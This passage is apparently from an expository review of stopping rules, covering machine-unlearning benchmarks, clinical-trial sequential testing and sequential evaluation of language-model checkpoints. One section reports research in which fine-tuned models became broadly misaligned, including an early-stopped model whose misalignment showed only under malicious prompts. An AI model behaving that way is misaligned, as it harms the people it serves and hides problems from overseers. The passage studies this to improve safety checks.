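when the result is below 1. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the *forget quality* and treat a high value as strong forgetting, with 0.05 as the usual threshold.

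A large p-value can mean that the two models behave alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The benchmark's three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, so the same difference between the models gives very different p-values on each set.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Gap at which p = 0.05 | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
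| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A model that differed from the retrained one by 0.15 would pass with 40 questions and fail with 200. A developer could therefore get a model to pass by asking fewer questions, even if it had forgotten nothing more. Using "not yet corrected" as the null hypothesis would remove this incentive.

A method can still fail a small test. In the original experiments, no method passed on the 40-question set, because the gaps were too large. For Phi-1.5, the smaller of the two models, every p-value was below 0.001, which by the formula means a gap of at least 0.43.

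Comparing p-values between checkpoints is also misleading. If two models have the same distribution, the p-value is about as likely to be 0.2 as 0.9, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest p-value may be choosing based on random variation. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) nevertheless describes a higher p-value as "signifying more complete forgetting".

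Maini and colleagues note that the truth ratio can also be misleading, because a model that produces gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so get the same ratios as a retrained model. To guard against this, they report general usefulness alongside forget quality.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a failure in the other direction. They used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 forget two authors. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which looked like a large improvement, but in the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word. That p-value is still far below the 0.05 threshold, so the benchmark would not have passed this model, but a developer who watched only the trend would have thought the run was going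 well. When Cho and colleagues scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality dropped drastically.

The developer can't calculate this p-value outside a benchmark because it requires a retrained model. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports runs in which forget quality peaked and then declined with further training, and leaves finding the peak without a retrained model to future work.

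### MASC: stopping when the forgotten words no longer dominate

Di Gennaro and colleagues designed an unlearning method whose training objective supplies its own stopping rule. The method, margin self-correction or MASC, asks at each position in a passage whether the model still prefers the true next token to the most plausible alternatives. It measures this with the *restricted margin*:

m = βz(y) − log Σ exp(βz(v))

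Here z(y) is the logit of the true token, the sum covers the k other tokens with the highest logits, and β is an adjustable constant. When β is 1, a margin of zero means that the true token is as probable as those k alternatives combined.

The developer chooses a limit ρ on the true token's share of the probability within this small group. A token violates the limit when

m > log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

and the *violation rate* is the share of tokens that do so, averaged over passages. Training pushes down only those tokens that violate the limit or come close to it. It leaves the others alone, which gives the objective a natural end. At regular intervals the method draws 8 to 16 passages from the forget set, outside the current training batch, and stops the first time their violation rate is at or below a tolerance α.

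The paper's Proposition 1 connects the violation rate to memorisation. If a passage has T tokens and no more than a share α of them violate the limit, then with β equal to 1

probability of exact reproduction ≤ ρ^((1−α)T)

with the exponent rounded up to a whole number. The proof is short. A token's probability among all possible tokens can't exceed its share within a smaller group that includes it, so each compliant token has a probability of at most ρ. The other tokens have a probability of at most 1, and the probability of the passage is the product of them all.

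One of the paper's benchmarks used ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.10. With these settings, at least 45 tokens in a 50-token passage must comply, so the probability of exact reproduction is at most 0.5⁴⁵, or about 3 in 100 trillion. The settings for TOFU were much looser, with ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.475. Only 27 of the 50 tokens must then comply, and the bound is 0.7²⁷, or about 7 in 100,000. Even the stricter settings give short secrets little protection, since the bound for a five-token secret is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent per attempt.

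The bound holds for a single passage, but the stopping rule checks an average over several. Suppose nine of ten equally long passages in the sample have no violations, while every token in the tenth violates the limit. The average violation rate is 10 per cent, so the run stops, although the model may still recite the tenth passage perfectly. The proposition also covers only exact reproduction after the original prompt. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent the model from conveying the same information in other words.

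α is easy to misread, because statisticians use the same letter for the probability of a type I error. In MASC it is a tolerance for tokens. Setting it to 0.10 allows a tenth of the sampled tokens to remain dominant, and does not mean that the run has a 10 per cent chance of stopping too soon. Nobody has calculated that chance for MASC. It depends on how much the violation rate varies between small samples and on how often the method checks.

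On TOFU, MASC took 88 seconds, compared with 305 to 983 for six other methods, and had the highest general usefulness score of the seven. Part of the time saved came from training only a small set of added weights, since training all the model's weights took 141 seconds. The timings exclude the time spent choosing a checkpoint for the other methods, so the comparison favors them.

The quality of the result depended on the data. MUSE is a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table compares MASC with the original and retrained models, using scores from 0 to 100.

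| Data and model | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: original | 99.70 | 47.12 | 69.13 |
| Books: retrained | 14.45 | 30.29 | 68.74 |
| Books: MASC | 0.90 | 30.90 | 65.30 |
| News: original | 57.25 | 66.45 | 54.90 |
| News: retrained | 20.26 | 32.55 | 55.31 |
| News: MASC | 1.10 | 19.37 | 23.14 |

On the book data, MASC took 65 seconds and came close to the retrained model on both knowledge scores. On the news data, the model it produced lost more than half the knowledge it should have kept and scored lower on knowledge of the forgotten articles than a model never trained on them. This is overshoot by the usual standard, and the stopping rule did not prevent it because the rule does not measure retained knowledge. Four of the six other methods kept more, but took 8 to 29 times as long.

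A developer can't assume the rule will work with another method. Di Gennaro and colleagues also tracked the violation rate under GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, and under SimNPO, a variant of NPO. After the same number of forget tokens, the rate had dropped steadily under MASC but barely changed under the other two, so the rule would not have stopped those runs. Yet both methods make the forget text less likely by the end of their usual, longer runs. The violation rate is a useful stop statistic for MASC largely because MASC trains directly on it, which is also a reason to check the result independently.

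Even within MASC, the threshold's meaning depends on other settings. When Di Gennaro and colleagues raised the number of alternatives k from 10 to 1,000 on TOFU, the combined weight of the alternatives made the margin smaller, and the run stopped after 74 steps instead of 82. Both runs met the stopping criterion, but a score for how far the model's answers differed from the forgotten ones fell from 0.700 to 0.365.

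### The last checkpoint with no significant harm

Early stopping can also limit the side effects of a fine-tune. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, most of them with two random seeds. They asked whether a model could learn to write such code before it became broadly misaligned. Their training causes the bad behaviour rather than correcting it, but the problem of choosing a checkpoint is similar.

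Their alignment test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each checkpoint with one from a model trained on secure code. They worked backwards from the end of the run and chose the first checkpoint at which the difference was not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05).

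Seven runs ended in emergent misalignment. At the chosen checkpoints, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task (range 75 to 100). This suggests that models often learn the skill before they become misaligned, and that the last steps of training can add harm for little benefit.

The criterion has the same flaw as TOFU's p-value, because it treats a failure to detect harm as evidence that there is none. If we treat the completions as independent, the 720 per model are enough to detect a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations, but with 72 the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.33. With a weaker test, later and more harmful checkpoints would therefore have passed as safe, and the reported share of the task learned would have been higher.

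In the paper's results at the end of training, the p-value was a poor guide to the size of the harm. In one run, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 1.02 points worse than its secure counterpart, with a p-value below 0.001, so it counted as misaligned. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.99 points worse with a p-value of 0.051, and a DeepSeek base model scored 1.34 points worse with a p-value of 0.205. Neither of these runs counted as misaligned.

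Searching backwards adds to the risk, because each harmful checkpoint tested could pass by luck, and the search ends at the first pass. A developer could instead require evidence that the harm is below a set limit, such as half a point.

The average of 93 per cent also depends on the subject of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Eleven had a checkpoint that met the criterion, but it came on average after only 39 per cent of the total fall in training loss, and always before 90 per cent. Giving reckless advice to patients is close to what the alignment test measures, so a model could hardly learn to do it without also becoming misaligned on the test.

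A model that passed the criterion could still be misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of the early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be malicious, evil or insecure, the early-stopped Qwen3 gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained version and 21 to 27 per cent for the version trained on secure code. The other model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was closer to its secure counterpart. For Qwen3, stopping early seems mainly to have kept the misalignment from showing under ordinary prompts.

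### What companies disclose

Little is publicly known about how the large AI companies decide when to stop their own corrective fine-tunes, though their researchers publish relevant experiments. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported how misalignment changed over 180 steps of correction, and SCRUB+R had four authors, two of them at Google DeepMind. But these papers describe research models, and publishing a method isn't evidence that a company uses it before releasing a product.

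Customers who fine-tune a company's model may not be able to choose a stopping point. Schreiber and Goldstein report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the final version of GPT-4o. They tried to create intermediate checkpoints by splitting the data and training on one part after another, but small parts produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the point where misalignment began. They then lowered the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, and could not check whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better.

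## Interim boundaries and alpha spending in clinical trials

None of these early-stopping rules includes a calculation of how much repeated checking raises the chance of a false stop. Medical statisticians have worked on that calculation since the 1950s. Patients join a clinical trial a few at a time, so the result may be clear long before the planned end. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* points out that some patients may then be receiving a treatment that the doctors could already have known to be inferior.

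The methods below all assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial, so each new patient adds information about one fixed quantity, the treatment effect.

### The cost of peeking

Suppose a trial compares a placebo with a drug that does nothing. The statistician divides the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get a *z-score*. By chance alone, the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time, the usual standard for significance. If the statistician recalculates it after every batch of patients and stops as soon as it passes 1.96, the drug has several chances to look effective.

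It was clear that anyone who kept testing would eventually find a significant result, but not how many tests it would take. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe answered this in 1969 by calculating the probabilities directly. The table compares their results for normally distributed data with the figures for a researcher who runs each test on an entirely new set of patients.

| Number of looks | False positives, same growing data (%) | False positives, new data each time (%) |
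|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 19 | 40 |
| 50 | 32 | 92 |

Most of the increase in the false-positive rate comes early, and the first five looks nearly triple it. The rate grows more slowly than it would if each look used entirely new data. Successive looks share most of their patients, so if the fourth finds no significant effect, the fifth probably won't either.

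The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a researcher who plans ten looks can keep the overall error at 5 per cent by requiring a p-value below 1.07 per cent each time. He also insisted that the trial's protocol state the number and timing of the looks in advance, because the right threshold depends on both.

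### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

An older method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, allows a look at the data after every observation. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War, in a group at Columbia University that did statistical work for the American military. One use of the test was inspecting goods, where each item either passes or fails.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether 2 per cent of a large batch is bad (the null hypothesis) or only 0.5 per cent (the alternative). After each item, the inspector calculates the *likelihood ratio*:

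Λ = probability of the results so far if the rate is 0.5% / probability of the same results if it is 2%

The inspector continues while Λ lies between the limits B and A. If Λ reaches A, the inspector decides for the lower rate, and if Λ falls to B, for the higher rate.

The limits follow from a short argument. Let α be the chance of deciding for the lower rate when the higher one is true, and β the chance of the opposite mistake. Take every sequence of results that ends in a decision for the lower rate. Each of these sequences is at least A times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher. Their total probability is 1 − β under the lower rate and α under the higher, so

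1 − β ≥ A · α

The same argument for the other decision gives β ≤ B · (1 − α). Wald therefore set A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). These values are slightly approximate, because the last item usually takes Λ a little past the limit. With both error rates at 5 per cent, A is 19 and B is 1/19.

It is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a running total. The inspector stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94. Each item changes it by a fixed amount:

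- a clean item adds log(0.995/0.98) = 0.0152
- a bad item subtracts log(0.02/0.005) = 1.386

194 clean items in a row are enough to accept the lower rate, since 194 × 0.0152 is just over the threshold of 2.94. One bad item cancels about 91 clean ones. Three bad items among the first 82 are enough to accept the higher rate.

The test takes about 330 items on average if the true rate is 0.5 per cent, and fewer if it is 2 per cent. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs about 520 items and decides for the lower rate if at most five are bad. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average at either rate.

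The guarantee doesn't cover rates in between. At a true rate of about 1.1 per cent, the clean and bad items balance, so the running total doesn't drift either way. The test then takes more than 400 items on average, and a single run could take far longer because there is no maximum. An inspector may be able to accept that, but a hospital needs a budget and an end date, and it usually can't gather a committee after each patient.

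### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

In a *group sequential test*, researchers fix the maximum sample in advance and analyse the data only a few times during the trial. Stuart Pocock published one set of stopping boundaries in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published another in 1979. For five equally spaced looks and a total error of 5 per cent, the trial stops when the absolute z-score reaches the values below. The *information fraction* is the share of the planned statistical information gathered so far. In a simple trial it is the share of the patients, but in a survival trial it is the share of the expected deaths, since a patient who is still alive adds little information.

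| Look | Information fraction | Pocock boundary (p-value) | O'Brien–Fleming boundary (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Pocock's rule uses the same z-score boundary at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule instead stops the trial when the accumulated difference between the groups reaches a fixed size. The z-score at look k is this difference divided by a quantity proportional to √k, so the z-score boundary is 4.56/√k. Stopping with a fifth of the patients therefore requires an observed effect five times as large as the one that would be enough at the end.

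Pocock's rule is better at detecting a large effect early, but it sets a higher threshold at the last look. A trial that runs to its end with a z-score of 2.2 succeeds under O'Brien–Fleming and fails under Pocock, although most readers unaware of the earlier looks would call the result significant. Pocock's rule also needs a larger maximum sample. For 90 per cent power with five looks, the maximum is about 21 per cent above that of a single test, compared with about 3 per cent for O'Brien–Fleming. This is much of the reason trialists tend to prefer O'Brien–Fleming, though they are also reluctant to end a trial on a handful of patients.

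### Where the constants come from

The numbers 2.41 and 2.04 look like universal constants, but they depend on how strongly the looks are correlated. The data at look j consist of everything from an earlier look i plus some new patients who are independent of it. The accumulated differences therefore have a covariance proportional to i. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which are proportional to √i and √j, gives

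correlation between looks i and j = √(i/j)

The z-scores at the first and fifth looks have a correlation of 0.45, and those at the fourth and fifth have a correlation of 0.89. With these correlations, if the drug has no effect, there is a 5 per cent chance that at least one of the five z-scores will exceed Pocock's boundary of 2.41 in either direction.

Five independent z-scores would need a boundary of 2.57 instead. Applying 2.41 to them would give a total error of 7.7 per cent. The formula assumes that all patients, early and late, tell us about the same effect. It would not hold if the treatment changed between looks, as a model in training does.

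### Spending the error over time

The first group sequential designs fixed the number and spacing of the looks before the trial began, but committees meet late and patients join faster or slower than expected. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with *alpha spending*. The statistician chooses a function α(t) in advance, which sets how much of the total error the trial may use by information fraction t. The function starts at zero and reaches the full 5 per cent at t = 1. At each look, the trial can use whatever error has become available since the last one.

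One of their functions imitates O'Brien–Fleming:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.96 when the total alpha is 5 per cent. The table compares the function above with one that approximates Pocock's boundary, α(t) = 0.05 · log(1 + (e − 1)t), and with spending alpha in proportion to t.

| Information fraction | O'Brien–Fleming type: error spent (%) | Pocock type: error spent (%) | Proportional: error spent (%) |
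|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.009 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a trial has one interim look at the halfway point and uses the O'Brien–Fleming type. The first boundary is the z-score with a two-sided p-value of 0.56 per cent, which is 2.77. There is 4.44 per cent left for the end, so the final boundary c must satisfy

P(|Z₁| < 2.77 and |Z₂| ≥ c) = 0.0444

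when the drug does nothing. With a correlation of √0.5 between the looks, c is 1.98. If the committee meets late, at 60 per cent of the information, it spends 1.14 per cent and the first boundary becomes 2.53. Nobody has to redesign the trial, because each boundary depends only on the looks that have already happened.

The guarantee assumes that the timing of the analyses does not depend on the results. A committee that sees a z-score of 2.6 and calls an extra meeting next week, hoping for 2.8, violates this assumption. Many programs apply the formula to benefit and harm separately, with 2.5 per cent for each, which raises the boundary at the halfway point from 2.77 to 2.96.

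### How early should a trial spend its error?

Any spending function that ends at 5 per cent controls the type I error, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, look for the boundaries that minimise the average sample size when the treatment has a specified effect, subject to a limit on type I error and, optionally, on type II error. Their program simulates 2,000 trials in which the treatment works and 2,000 in which it doesn't, then finds the boundaries that do best on those simulations.

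Ham and colleagues compared designs on a one-sided problem with an effect of half a standard deviation and at most 100 patients. With five looks, the optimal design needed 30.2 patients on average, the Pocock type 33.1, proportional spending (which they call "Lan–DeMets") 34.8, and the O'Brien–Fleming type 45.2. The optimal design spent its error very early. With three looks, it had used 4.49 of its 5 per cent by the first look, twice as much as the Pocock type.

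Ham and colleagues think early spending is preferable when the aim is to reject the null hypothesis with as few patients as possible. Their example is unusually favourable to that conclusion. A single test needs about 34 patients to detect an effect of this size with 90 per cent power, and their trial allowed 100, so it had almost enough data to finish by the first of its three looks. They also set no limit on type II error. In a trial whose maximum is just large enough for 90 per cent power, spending 4.49 per cent at the first look and the rest at the end would reduce the power to under 80 per cent. Real trials are usually closer to this case, because patients are expensive.

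Ham and colleagues' medical example has a similar weakness. They reanalysed a trial of electronic alerts that prompted doctors to reconsider drugs that can damage the kidneys. Among 3,298 patients on one type of drug, 27 per cent in the alert group and 31 per cent in the control group got worse, needed dialysis or died. They reran the trial 2,000 times with eight looks, shuffling the order of the patients each time. Their design needed 2,491 patients on average, compared with 2,666 for O'Brien–Fleming, a saving of 7 per cent. But they had tuned their boundaries to the effect that the finished trial found, which nobody could have known at the start. They acknowledge that the design is optimal only for the effect the user specifies, so this saving is probably close to the best case.

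### Testing without a planned end

Information fractions make sense only if there is a planned total. Without one, a researcher can still divide the error over an endless series of looks, for example by allowing 2.5 per cent at the first, 1.25 at the second, and half the previous amount at each later look, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) studies spending plans of this kind, based on geometric series. These plans don't depend on how the looks are correlated, but their thresholds soon become strict. By the tenth look in this example, only 0.005 per cent is available.

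*Anytime-valid tests* solve the problem differently, and are easiest to understand as gambling. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, the sceptic can't expect to make money with any betting strategy, so if the sceptic becomes rich, the null hypothesis is probably false.

The inspection example translates directly. The null hypothesis is that 2 per cent of items are bad, and the sceptic bets that the rate is really 0.5 per cent. A clean item multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. A bad one multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is

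0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

so the bet is exactly fair. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the average multiplier is about 0.992 and the sceptic tends to lose, so the same bet also tests the broader hypothesis that the rate is at least 2 per cent. After any number of items, the sceptic's wealth equals Wald's likelihood ratio.

Wealth of this kind is an example of an *e-process*. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, define one as a quantity that is never negative, starts with an expected value of at most 1, and is not expected to grow at any step if the null hypothesis is true. For any e-process E and any threshold c, *Ville's inequality* states that, under the null hypothesis,

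P(E ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Suppose the sceptic decides to stop playing on reaching £20. The game is still fair, so the expected final wealth is at most £1. If the chance of reaching £20 were more than one in twenty, those wins alone would push the expected wealth above £1. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent, therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever rejecting it wrongly. Because this limit holds however often the researcher checks, they can look after every item, stop when money runs out, and resume next year with more data.

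### What this freedom costs

In the inspection example, the sceptic's wealth reaches £20 after 198 clean items in a row, only four more than Wald's test requires. But a sceptic who has met some bad items may need many more. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 per cent and the inspection budget runs out after about 520 items. The fixed test described earlier would detect the lower rate 95 per cent of the time, while the sceptic would have reached £20 by then only about 83 per cent of the time. The sceptic's method has less power because it allows looking at the results at any time.

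Polson and colleagues show that the expected time to reach a threshold b is close to log(b)/μ, where μ is the average growth of the log wealth per observation. Here μ is 0.0082, so a sceptic who can keep inspecting for as long as necessary needs about 370 items on average, fewer than the fixed test requires. Most runs finish early, but a few take a very long time.

These figures also assume that the sceptic bet on the right alternative. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the null hypothesis is still false, but a bet designed for 0.5 per cent needs about 2,500 items on average to reject it. If the rate is 1.2 per cent, the sceptic's losses on bad items outweigh the gains on clean ones, and the wealth tends towards zero. The test is still valid, as it would be if the sceptic never bet and the wealth stayed at 1, but it will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis.

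The sceptic can split the £1 between several bets. Polson and colleagues list as a basic property that any weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process. With 50p on a rate of 0.5 per cent and 50p on a rate of 1 per cent, the sceptic does reasonably well in either case. At worst, one bet has to grow twice as much as it would with the full £1, which takes about 85 more items on average at a true rate of 0.5 per cent.

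Ham and colleagues suggest using anytime-valid tests when data are plentiful and the researcher may want to keep watching indefinitely, as in experiments on the users of a large website. They suggest group sequential tests when each observation is expensive and there is a firm limit on the number of observations.

### Trials that stop early exaggerate

A stopping boundary can control the error in deciding whether a treatment works without giving a good estimate of how well it works. A trial stops early when its results look unusually good, which is usually partly due to luck.

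The five-look boundaries show how strong this selection can be. In a trial that would have 90 per cent power with a single test at the end, the expected z-score at the first look is 1.45. Crossing Pocock's boundary of 2.41 at that look requires an observed effect at least 1.66 times the true one. Crossing O'Brien and Fleming's requires one at least 3.15 times the true effect, which happens in only about one trial in a thousand. By the fourth look, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is below the expected z-score, so a trial can cross it without overestimating the effect.

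In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. They measured each treatment's effect by its relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so a lower number means a more effective treatment. They then divided the relative risk in the trials stopped early by that in the others. The pooled ratio was 0.71, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the full-length trials of a treatment found a relative risk of 0.80, a reduction of a fifth, we would expect the trials stopped early to find about 0.57, a reduction of more than two fifths.

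Large gaps occurred in truncated trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio did not depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the full-length trials taken together did not show a significant benefit.

Trial statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, replied in the same journal. They accepted that truncated trials overestimate effects but objected to comparing them with trials that weren't stopped early. If trials whose results are high by chance stop early, the remaining trials underestimate the effect on average, which makes them a poor standard for judging the others.

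To illustrate the objection, suppose many identical trials use the design with one interim look at the halfway point and a boundary of 2.77. All have the same true effect and enough patients for 90 per cent power.

| | Share of trials (%) | Average estimate, as a multiple of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 32 | 1.49 |
| Ran to the end | 68 | 0.89 |
| All trials, weighted by number of patients | 100 | 1.00 |

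The weighted average is exactly right because of a theorem of Wald's. As long as the decision to stop uses only the data so far, the expected total of all the observations equals the true effect multiplied by the expected number of patients. Early stopping therefore does not mislead someone who pools every trial and gives the small ones less weight. Leaving out the trials that stopped early, as a cautious reviewer might, would underestimate the effect.

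If the true relative risk is 0.80, the unfair comparison in the invented trials above would produce a ratio of 0.87. That accounts for a substantial part of the distance from 1 to the 0.71 found by Bassler and colleagues, but leaves a good deal unexplained. Larger true effects or earlier stopping would lower the ratio, and so would including trials whose investigators stopped on impulse and reported the decision as planned. We can't separate these explanations using the published figures.

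The theorem also helps only when there are other trials to pool. Hao Wang, Gary Rosner and Steven Goodman (2016) described a "freezing effect" in which a trial that stops early for benefit discourages further research on the question. The exaggerated estimate may then be the only one that doctors have. Statisticians can correct it with methods that account for the stopping rule, but the corrected estimate is still uncertain because the trial was short.

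### The E20 guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, endorsed a draft guideline, E20, on 25 June 2025. It would set common rules for *adaptive designs*, trials that use interim results to make changes planned in advance. Stopping early is the simplest such change. Others include altering the sample size or dropping one of two doses.

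The FDA's draft guidance *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is fairly permissive about early stopping. It says that a carefully planned interim analysis may add little uncertainty if the stopping rules are appropriate, an independent committee monitors the data, and the trial still gathers enough safety information. But it warns that ordinary methods of analysis usually produce biased estimates and too many false positives in an adaptive trial. For example, when a trial changes its sample size in response to the estimated effect, ignoring the change in the analysis can more than double the type I error rate.

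It also asks the company running the trial to specify the number and timing of the looks beforehand, and to justify an adaptive design by comparing it with simpler ones. An adaptive design may be a poor choice when patients join quickly and their results take a long time to arrive, because most patients will already be in the trial by the time anyone can act on the first results.

Industry groups liked the draft ICH E20 guideline overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs. They argued that this would take more effort than ICH expects for an ordinary trial, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes requests for more worked examples and for clearer recognition of newer designs that test several treatments or diseases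 at once.

E20 appears to still be a draft. The ICH met again in November 2026, but the guideline reported as adopted in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* covers drug shelf life. Existing regional guidance remains in force until the ICH adopts a final version of E20.

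## What carries over when the thing tested is a model in training

A saved checkpoint, like a drug in a clinical trial, stays the same throughout testing, so a developer can use trial methods on it with almost no changes. A training run is harder to test because it produces a different model at every checkpoint. Some trial methods then fail, and others still work but require more resources.

### Testing one frozen checkpoint

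When the weights are frozen, the true bad-answer rate is fixed, and every new answer adds information about it. The developer can check the results after each batch, or after each prompt with an anytime-valid test, if the prompts are a random sample of the relevant kind and the grading is reliable.

Checkpoint 7 of the invented run has a true bad-answer rate of 0.5 per cent. A sceptic who bets on that rate against the null hypothesis of 1 per cent multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99 after each good answer and halves it after each bad one. Starting from £1, the stake takes about 1,940 prompts on average to reach £20. The fixed test used a similar number, 2,000, but showed that this checkpoint's rate was below 1 per cent only 79 per cent of the time.

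Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to the recorded answers of 206 models that take both images and text. The full benchmark has about 14,400 questions, but testing could stop after a fifth of them if a model's score only needed to be known to within 2.5 points. Comparing two leading models usually took at most 40 per cent of the questions when their scores differed by more than 2 points, but typically took all of them when the gap was below 1.2 points.

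They also report that their method separated 76 per cent of 1,000 pairs, against 55 per cent for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison favours the sequential method, which could continue well past 1,200 questions. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, likewise found that the savings depend on difficulty and that separating models with similar scores may need almost the full benchmark. For a developer deciding when to stop, rejecting checkpoint 1, at 16 per cent, takes few questions, but the checkpoints that matter for the decision are close to the tolerance and may take many more.

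### Fewer human labels with an imperfect judge

Human grading is expensive, and an AI judge is cheap but makes mistakes. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, combine the two in a method called SOLD, which compares an old and a new version of a model on a fixed pool of prompts. For each prompt, the outcome Y is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of Y over the pool, θ, is the change in accuracy. With a tolerance δ, SOLD tests four null hypotheses:

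1. θ ≤ δ
2. θ ≥ −δ
3. θ ≥ δ
4. θ ≤ −δ

Rejecting the first hypothesis means that the update improved the model, rejecting the second means that it made the model worse, and rejecting both the third and the fourth means that the change is negligible. Each hypothesis has its own sceptic, who starts with £1 and rejects the hypothesis on reaching £2/α, or £40 when α is 5 per cent. The threshold is £40 rather than £20 because, whatever the true θ, two true hypotheses could lead to a wrong decision if rejected. Each of these has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being rejected, so the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5 per cent, whenever labelling stops.

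The judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt. SOLD then draws one prompt at a time for a human to label, and each label gives an estimate of θ:

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

Here m is the judge's prediction for that prompt, μ is the average prediction over the pool, and r is how often SOLD draws the prompt relative to uniform sampling. If the judge is too generous, the labels correct for this on average. For the first hypothesis, the sceptic's wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ is the size of the bet.

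The bet must be small enough that the wealth can never become negative. Suppose μ is 0.08, δ is 0.05, and the judge assigns a 99 per cent probability that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly, so that m is 0.985. If the human label is −1 and r is 1, Z is about −1.9, and the largest safe bet is 0.51. If SOLD drew the prompt only a fifth as often, the same label would make Z about −9.8, and the largest safe bet would be 0.10. The sceptic has to stay within this limit even if no such label ever appears.

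Neyman allocation, the usual way to choose prompts, minimises the variance of the estimate, so it seldom picks prompts on which the judge is confident. SOLD draws each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. In simulations with pools of 3,000 prompts, Neyman allocation needed 6.49 times as many labels as SOLD on average. Uniform sampling needed 2.45 times as many without the judge and 1.16 times as many with it, so most of SOLD's saving over uniform sampling without the judge came from using the judge.

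The advantage was larger in replays of real updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Uniform sampling needed 5.41 times as many labels without the judge and 1.36 times as many with it. No method made a wrong decision in the 28,800 runs across these replays and a similar set on question-answering systems.

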